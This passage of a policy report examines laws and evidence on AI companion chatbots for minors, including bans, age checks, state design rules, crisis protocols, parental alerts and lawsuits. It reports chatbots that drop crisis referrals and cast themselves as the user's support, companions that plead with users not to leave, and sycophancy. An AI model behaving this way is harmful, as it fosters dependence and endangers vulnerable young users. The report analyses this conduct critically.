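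Amy Orben, who co-leads the Bradford trial, describes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) how adults worried about novels, radio and television before smartphones. Each time, politicians turned to scientists, who started almost from nothing because they had no theory to carry over from the previous technology. By the time they had good evidence, the public had moved on to a newer worry.

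Haidt and Rausch reply that parents today are reacting to changes they see in their own children, not to distant headlines as in the 1950s panic over comic books. The distinction is fair, but parents who have read about the dangers of phones may also be quicker to blame a phone for a bad mood.

Past panics are a reason to distrust alarm as evidence, but they don't show that a particular product is safe. People call the worry about radio serials a panic because it looks silly now, but they don't use the word for the worry about cigarettes, which was correct. Critics of companions can also question the product thousands of times and publish its answers, which critics of radio could not do. Orben's account gives some support to early action, because if good research always arrives late, a government that waits for it will always act late. A temporary limit, with research funding and a review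 date, would address both her concern and Haidt's.

### Character.AI shuts its chats to minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. According to Psychiatric Times, the company capped their use at two hours a day and phased out their access. Many young users posted in online forums, expressing panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens".

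Supporters of a ban could read these posts as proof of dependence, opponents could read them as proof that the company took away something valuable, and both could be right about the same child. The posts can't show how many users felt this way, or whether those who grieved later turned to people, to ChatGPT or to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

Researchers could still use the withdrawal to answer some of these questions. A user aged 17 years and 11 months lost access while one aged 18 years and one month kept it, and the two are otherwise much alike. Researchers with access to Character.AI's records could invite users just under and just over 18 to take a survey and compare their loneliness and sleep a few months later.

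The grief also matters when deciding how to introduce a ban. A law could bar new users under 18 immediately but give existing ones more time to leave and offer them help from a person. That would spare a distressed 15-year-old an abrupt loss, but it would also keep the most attached users on the product longest.

### The GUARD Act

The main American proposal for a ban is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) lists its main provisions. The bill would:

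- ban AI companions for minors
- make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals
- impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others

It would also require every chatbot to verify its users' ages, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by late June. Also in June, the House of Representatives passed its own child-safety package. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences between the two chambers left the outcome unclear. In August, another Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. According to Law360's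 *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, these proposals conflict with the House package, which several senators have called "toothless".

By mid-November, senators hoped to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one that would let more victims of sexual exploitation sue online platforms, but does not mention the GUARD Act. If the Senate does not pass the GUARD Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

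The definition of a companion is the bill's weak point. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) describes the banned products as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. A patient maths tutoring chatbot that asks why a pupil seems discouraged does all three. Hawley denies that the bill bans children from chatbots, and a court might well read the definition narrowly. But a company facing criminal penalties may exclude minors from a general-purpose chatbot rather than argue about whether the definition covers it. A narrower definition would cover too little, because children can use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion whatever its maker intended.

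### Australia's under-16 limit

Australia's ban is the closest large-scale test, although it covers social media and not companions. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. Platforms that systematically fail to take these steps can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

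By March 2026, platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today. This figure may overstate the success of the under-16s ban, since Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* notes that many people hold several accounts and that the figure leaves out new ones.

Surveys of children give a better measure. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

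| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

(The last row covers only children who had used social media.)

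Australia has roughly two million children of this age, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer of them had an account. Many of the rest kept theirs with little effort. About half of those who still had one (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had needed a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* concludes that the early figures mostly reflect companies' willingness to break the law. The regulator is investigating five platforms.

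A separate study from the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not affect. That contrast may be an early sign of a small effect.

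Many children had not planned to comply with the law. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 Australian adolescents in the six weeks before it took effect. Only 25% of the social media users planned to stop, while 35% planned to get round the law and keep using an account. Another 34% planned to keep using social media without an account, which many platforms allow.

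The regulator found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. When asked how the law had affected them, 65.4% of children reported no effect, 19.9% a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. These results are weak evidence that keeping children off social media doesn't help them. In the trials that May and colleagues pooled, cutting down on social media reduced depression by about 0.25 standard deviations. If one child in ten gained that much and the others gained nothing, the average would improve by only 0.025 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The regulator also says the conditions for wider effects are not yet in place.

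The Australian government defends the limit by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). It argues that teenagers drink too, but the law helps parents say no and changes what seems normal. The survey partly supports this. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow.

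That benefit would be smaller for companions, because few children use one to keep up with their friends. Children would also have less reason to evade a ban. But evasion might be easier, since a child can switch companion apps without persuading anyone else to, and a regulator would have to watch hundreds of small companies as well as ten large platforms.

The growing share of parents who don't know about their child's social media use is a more serious warning. The regulator suggests that children may be hiding it or parents may assume the law has worked. A girl who isn't supposed to have an AI companion may not want to tell her mother that it said something frightening. If she has passed as an adult, she will also get the version with the fewest protections.

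The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions, so the law doesn't seem to have pushed them from Instagram to chatbots. But most were still on social media, so they had little to replace.

### How companies estimate age

Any ban needs age assurance, which means finding out or estimating how old a user is. The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth, but any child can enter a false one. An identity document is much more reliable, but some people don't have one and a child can borrow a parent's. Software can also estimate age from a photograph of the user's face. It can usually tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but people just under and just over 18 look alike, so it makes most of its mistakes close to the age limit.

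When OpenAI introduced age estimation in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the system uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the product over time. If the system estimates that someone is probably under 18, or the result is inconclusive, ChatGPT switches to a version with more restrictions, for instance on sexual and violent role-play. An adult given the restricted version can regain full access by taking a selfie for an outside age-checking company.

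Even an accurate age classifier misjudges many adults, because adults far outnumber minors. If a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, a classifier that catches 90% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
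| All users | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 135,000 people, and a third of them are adults. If only 20,000 of the million users were minors, the same classifier would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

The company can make the classifier stricter, but it would then misjudge more adults. If a stricter setting caught 98% of the 100,000 minors and misjudged 15% of the adults, it would miss only 2,000 minors, but 135,000 adults would have to prove their age. The right setting depends on what happens to the people it flags. An adult who briefly gets a tamer ChatGPT loses little, so OpenAI can flag people when in doubt. An app that locks out everyone it flags will lose customers with each mistake, and its maker will be tempted to let more minors through.

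Average error rates also don't show the ages of the minors a check misses. If younger adolescents are more susceptible, a classifier that caught every 13-year-old but missed a third of 17-year-olds would do much less harm than one that missed the same number of minors spread evenly across ages. A law that requires age checks should therefore also require companies to report errors for each year of age.

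Ambrose proposes that parents mark a phone or tablet as a child's when they set it up. The device would pass that mark to any app or website with age-restricted content, which would have to block the user. No one would have to guess a user's age, and no adult would have to prove anything. But the mark would be optional, so it would protect children only if their parents had thought to use it. Lonely children whose parents take little notice of their phones may need protection most but would be the least likely to get it.

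### Privacy and free speech

Age checks also require adults to give up some privacy so that companies can identify children. This loss of privacy matters more with a companion than at a wine shop, because users tell companions things they tell nobody else. If a company stores a copy of a woman's passport with her conversations about her marriage, a single leak could expose both.

Supporters of age checks can answer that a separate company can inspect the document, tell the app only whether the user is over 18, and then delete it. Estimating age first also reduces the number of adults who would have to prove their age, from 900,000 to 45,000 in the example above. But estimates based on behaviour require the company to analyse how people use the chatbot, which also intrudes on their privacy. Users also have to trust the checking company to delete what it collects. The GUARD Act's requirement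 that every chatbot verify ages is hard to justify on these grounds, because it would put the same burden on a shop's customer-service bot as on a simulated girlfriend.

Restrictions on chatbots may also restrict speech. Civil liberties groups call the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, and ITIF accuses the bill of "trampling free speech". Minors in the United States have free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California cited studies linking such games to aggression, but the Court held that ambiguous proof was not enough because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

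If courts treat a companion's replies as protected speech in the same way, American law will put the burden of proof on the state, where Haidt does not want it. The state would have to show that companions harm minors, and the studies available in 2026 could hardly do so. Supporters of a ban can reply that a companion is a product that acts on its user, not a work that expresses somebody's ideas. They can also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to let Texas require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. That decision concerned sexual material that the state may lawfully keep from minors, so it would support an age limit on erotic role-play much better than one on everyday conversation, such as a chatbot asking about a child's day.

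In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban on social media for under-15s, according to Techdirt, a technology site that opposes such laws. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reported that challenges to Australia's under-16 limit were due to be heard in November.

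## Design rules, crisis duties and parental controls

Most US states with laws on AI companions allow minors to use the companions but regulate how the companions behave. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws passed by the start of September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten set stricter rules for minors. New York and California have since added much more detailed laws.

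The rules are aimed at different harms:

| Requirement | Harm it is meant to prevent | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Mistaking simulated care for real care | All twelve states |
| Crisis protocol | Missing or encouraging self-harm | All twelve states |
| Limits on features | Manipulation, dependence, sexual talk | Most of the twelve, New York in most detail |
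| Time limits | Dependence, displacement | California, from July 2027 |
| Parental tools | Heavy or hidden use | Several states, including Connecticut and Georgia |
| Independent audits | Safeguards that exist only on paper | California, by 2029 |

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Most companion users already know that they are talking to software, so a notice tells them little.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured the effect of showing users a notice. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim.

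| Notice | Average change in opinion (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, although 97.8% of the people in the labelled group remembered it. In every group, 98–99% knew that they had talked to an AI. People who learned the chatbot's goal were influenced half as much, but they did not leave sooner. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0).

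The equivalent for an AI companion would be to show a girl the instructions given to her simulated boyfriend, especially any to keep her talking. That might make her warier, though the experiment tested adults' political opinions, not adolescents' attachments. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not to explain the AI's goals.

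Reminders might even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that a lonely person may feel lonelier when told that their only source of support isn't human. People also often confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached. They fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They have no trial showing that reminders cause these harms, and they call for research into when to send reminders.

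How often a reminder appears depends on the state. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) compares the intervals for continuous conversations:

| State | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Georgia, Washington | Every hour | Every three hours |
| California (until 2027), Oregon | Every three hours | Once, at the start |
| New York | At the start and every three hours | The same |

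Few adolescents will see a reminder that appears only after three hours of continuous use. A boy who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see it. He would see an hourly reminder, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would lead him to stop.

### Crisis protocols

Chatbots already do what most crisis laws require, at least when a user plainly discloses suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026 in which a simulated user made such a disclosure to one of 17 chatbots. The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply 99.7% of the time, and nearly always named a particular service.

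The simulated user then declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and kept refusing until the chatbot stopped recommending help, up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five cases where the team could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

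After the user changed the subject, Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while the Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply to a refusal. A good response takes more than persistence, and only 2% of the replies that urged outside help tried to find out what was stopping the user from seeking it, as someone trained in suicide prevention would. The simulated users had no stated age, and the team tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add.

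A law that requires only a referral would treat all 17 chatbots as equally safe. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) goes further by requiring a chatbot to make another referral, consistent with clinical best practice, if a user expresses a risk again after the first. But a user who only turns down help has not expressed the risk again, so this second duty may never apply. The law also covers only statements "clearly indicating" a risk, although chatbots are worse at recognising hints than explicit statements.

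California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had made its filter more sensitive. The number also won't show whether anyone called those services.

In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) argue that a written protocol is not evidence that a chatbot behaves safely. They propose independent tests with standard scenarios of young people in crisis, fixed thresholds for failure, and new tests after every major update. Newer versions were less persistent in Nepal's study, which supports retesting. Regulators could build on the 22 criteria that Mock and colleagues refined over 11 rounds with clinicians, which cover whether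 a chatbot checks for immediate danger and helps an adolescent find a trusted adult.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's law regulates the simulated relationship itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It bars companies from offering twelve kinds of "unsafe" features to minors, or to anyone they have not established is an adult.

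Four of the twelve concern plainly dangerous replies. A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. It may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help, produce sexually explicit material, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. The other eight concern companionship and deception. They forbid a chatbot to:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
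- imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority
- express personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or be sycophantic
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct reply
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bans by regulation

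Some evidence supports this approach. Kim's experiment linked a caring style to greater closeness, and in Mock's tests a few lines of instructions greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence. But nobody has shown that adolescents who use a plainer chatbot for months end up less lonely or less dependent.

The list is also hard to apply to everyday conversation. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT on Tuesday that she is dreading a maths test, and writes on Friday that she passed. A friendly reply might be, "Well done, I'm so happy for you! You were dreading it on Tuesday. How do you feel now?"

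| Words in the reply | Rule they may break | How clear the breach is |
|---|---|---|
| "Well done" | No flattery | Doubtful, since the praise is deserved, but the law does not define flattery |
| "I'm so happy for you" | No suggestion of human emotions | Fairly clear, although people also use the phrase as mere politeness |
| "You were dreading it on Tuesday" | No personal information older than 12 hours | Clear |
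| "How do you feel now?" | No unprompted questions about emotions | Doubtful, since her news may invite the question |

The reply as a whole might also imply a personal relationship. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue over one such message, but penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. A cautious company might therefore have ChatGPT answer, "Congratulations on passing. Would you like to go over the questions you got wrong?" Most adolescents in Kim's experiment would probably like that reply less, though it might be almost as useful.

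Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Supporters can answer that a bond with a companion forms through thousands of ordinary, responsive messages, so a law that allowed each of them could hardly prevent the bond. The attorney general can also clarify the terms by regulation. Her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

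The 12-hour rule has a more serious flaw. It would stop a chatbot from connecting warning signs days apart, such as a boy's remark on Monday that he isn't sleeping and another on Friday that his family will be better off soon. The rule makes no exception for safety, and it would also prevent a homework helper from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting users control what a companion remembers. This would avoid both problems but leave the decision to the adolescents most attached to the companion.

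The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring software, language-learning apps and shopping assistants, which it said do not cause the harms the bill is meant to prevent. The final law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, research or technical assistance, if they can't discuss anything else. A maths-tutoring chatbot that can also talk about a pupil's bad day would therefore still be covered.

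### California's time limits and audits

SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. An early version would also have barred rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The legislature dropped that rule before passing the bill.

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might effectively ban chatbots for minors. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to work on another bill that would build on SB 243.

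Newsom signed the result, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets minors use a companion chatbot must, from July 2027, apply these default settings:

- no memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day in total

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings, so a girl whose parents never look at her phone keeps the strictest ones. Optional parental controls would leave her with no protection. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a company could still connect the boy's remarks on Monday and Friday.

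SB 1119's daily time limit applies to each company separately, so a boy with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day. The law also sets no minimum break between sessions and does not require an overnight block, which families in the British study of social media restrictions found the easiest restriction to enforce.

The evidence that parents' limits work is only indirect. *Associations between media parenting practices and early adolescent screen use* examined 10,048 Americans aged 12 and 13. Those whose parents set limits spent less time on screens and had fewer problems with social media, games and phones. Those whose parents used screens as a reward or punishment spent more time on them. *Prospective associations between media parenting practices and adolescent video game use* found that limits also predicted less gaming one and two years later. But parents who set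 limits may differ from other parents in ways that explain these results, and neither study concerned chatbots. The Bradford trial will give better evidence on time limits, though only for social media.

SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping a child hide their use from parents. This wording is narrower than New York's. Praise counts as excessive only if it is "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could tell the girl "well done" for passing her test. It could also ask how she felt, but saying "I'm so happy for you" would still be risky because it could count as claiming to have emotions.

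SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors and sets no later date for the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new protections don't start until July. California may therefore have neither the three-hourly reminders nor the new time limits for six months in 2027.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company will have to assess the risks to children and document what it did to reduce them. Outside auditors must check its compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Audits could deter a company from abandoning unwelcome research, as Meta did with Project Mercury. But the full reports are confidential, and the public will see only a high-level summary. The law also sets no failure rate above which a company must withdraw its chatbot.

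Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers the makers of Character.AI and Replika, whose products did far worse in Liao's tests than most of the general-purpose chatbots from larger companies.

### Connecticut and the word "capable"

Connecticut nearly adopted a much stricter test. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes a version of the state's bill that would have barred companies from giving minors a companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic talk and putting validation of a user's beliefs above factual accuracy. The law firm warned that this test might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

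The warning was reasonable. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its maker can make a harmful reply very rare but can hardly rule it out. Suppose a company makes its chatbot so safe that only one conversation in 100,000 contains a forbidden reply. Over a million conversations, the chance of at least one such reply is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

The company could foresee this, so its chatbot would fail the test just as a careless rival's would. The test would give companies little reason to make harm rarer. Critics who put the burden of proof on makers might accept that result, but they would then be supporting a ban and should defend it as one.

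The law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026 does not contain the test. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) confirms that the test appeared in an earlier version, but Tobey and colleagues still described it as Connecticut's rule in September. The signed law allows a company to offer companions to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms.

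This rewards effort but could require little of companies. The law does not define the industry's standards, and if every companion maker uses weak safeguards, matching them may be enough to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law also leaves terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined.

The signed law's most precise rule forbids a companion to simulate distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave. That would cover a reply De Freitas and colleagues used in their experiment, "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is less clear whether the rule covers hinting that there is something left to say, which kept people talking longest. Another clause, which bans statements designed to discourage breaks, might cover such hints. But both clauses apply only to techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company could argue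 that nobody intended a reply that emerged from tuning for engagement. California's ban on discouraging breaks has no such condition.

### The EU, China and the US Congress

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour and they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged a 13-year-old to starve herself could fall under the ban, whatever its maker intended. The ban would be much harder to apply to a companion that slowly displaced her friends, because nobody has yet measured that harm in adolescents. The European Commission's research centre began studying young people's use of chatbots only in July 2026, according to Liao and colleagues.

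In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for "human-like" AI services. Companies could not design these services to replace social contact or induce dependence, and would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use them for emotional companionship. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. No American state law discussed here goes that far, but a human takeover would also mean that strangers read a user's most private messages.

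The main alternative in the US Congress to the GUARD Act's ban is the SAFE BOTS Act, a House bill introduced in late 2025 that would impose lighter duties. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI, give them crisis contacts and suggest a break after three hours. It would also override state laws on the same matters, which could cancel some of New York's and California's rules. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026.

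### Teen modes and alerts to parents

Companies have introduced some of these protections themselves. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. Parents can then set hours when the teenager can't use it and turn off memory or voice chat, but they can't read the conversations. Either side can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. In March 2025 Character.AI began offering parents a weekly summary of their teenager's time spent and favourite characters. In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see which topics their children discussed.

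These tools help most when parents and teenagers already cooperate. OpenAI's controls also include the most disputed feature, an alert to parents if ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. Human reviewers check these cases before an alert goes out. The alert could save the life of a teenager whose parents care but haven't noticed anything wrong.

Other teenagers may be in danger from a parent. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study in which child safety experts judged chatbots' replies, includes a message from a child who wants to leave home with a little brother without anyone noticing. If they are running from a violent father, an alert could reveal their plan to him. Even an alert that quoted nothing from the chat could lead hostile parents to find out that their daughter is gay, because they would ask her what she had been talking about.

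SB 1119 partly allows for cases where notifying a parent would endanger the child. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify a parent. But a company can judge the risk only from what the child has written, and a frightened child may never have mentioned a dangerous parent. A later clause lacks this exception. If a company learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot, it must notify a parent "if practicable".

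False alarms would make these problems more common. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts, 100 are in immediate danger in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but they would have to read private conversations to do it.

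Alerts may also make teenagers less open, even when their parents pose no danger to them. Adolescents confide in chatbots partly because they expect the conversations to stay private, and California's law rightly requires companies to warn them that a parent may be told. Some will then say less or move to an app that sends no alerts. Nobody has measured how many would react this way, or how many parents respond to an alert in a way that helps. A company could test whether a choice of contact helps by letting some teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and comparing how many of them keep talking about their distress with how many of the others do.

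## Lawsuits and liability

Rules such as New York's and California's set in advance what companies may offer minors, whereas a court hearing a lawsuit decides afterwards whether a company broke a duty it already had. None of the suits against chatbot makers discussed here had reached a jury by the start of December 2026, so the social media cases are the best guide to how the chatbot suits might go.

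### Four legal theories

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to an AI companion every night, and whenever she says goodnight, it generates messages pleading with her to stay. After a year of too little sleep, she is depressed and failing at school, and her parents sue the companion's maker.

The girl's parents could argue that the design is defective. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the maker was careful. One test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents use this test against OpenAI. Another is whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. For this test, the girl's parents could point to Flourish, the companion app that, in De Freitas's tests, never pressured users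 to stay.

The parents' second argument could be failure to warn. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that makers of children's products may have to give parents enough information to judge the risk and step in. The parents would have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, which could be hard if they never knew their daughter had the app.

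Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a negligence claim concerns the company's conduct more than its product. A company would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care if it had tested which farewell messages kept users online longest but never checked how late its young users stayed up.

State attorneys general rely mainly on the fourth theory, deception under consumer protection law. They compare what a company told the public with what it knew. They usually don't have to prove that the deception injured any particular child, and a court can impose a penalty for each violation.

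Companies often reply that a chatbot is a service, because strict liability generally applies only to products. If a court agreed, the girl's parents would have to prove that the company was careless. But calling a chatbot a service does not remove all liability. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence.

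### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbot makers also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects what their chatbots write. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, compared the suit over Sewell Setzer's death to earlier suits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides and violence. Courts had dismissed those suits. The company added that damages would restrict the public's right to receive speech.

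The comparison has some force, since users read a companion's replies much as they read a novel. But a novelist decides what to write and publishes the same book for everybody, whereas nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences Setzer read, and the software adapted them to him. Even if the replies are speech, the company may still be liable for them. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence.

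The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. If a stranger posts something cruel about a girl on Instagram, she can sue the stranger but usually not Meta. The defence fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. A company could argue that its model learned from other people's text, or that a user wrote the character's persona. Section 230 might well protect the company from a claim about the persona itself, but it is much harder to see how it would cover a reply that no user wrote.

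Section 230 has not always protected social media companies either. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the defence and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. The plaintiffs in such cases mainly challenge how the companies designed their platforms rather than individual posts.

### The social media cases

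Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, courts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. These verdicts encouraged later suits.

New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the jury found thousands of violations, with penalties totalling $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal.

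Later that month, Meta settled with 48 states during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Meta pays up to $18 billion over ten years.
- Users under 18 have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- Meta stops showing young users how many likes or reactions posts receive.
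- Young users can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement needed court approval when the parties announced it. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

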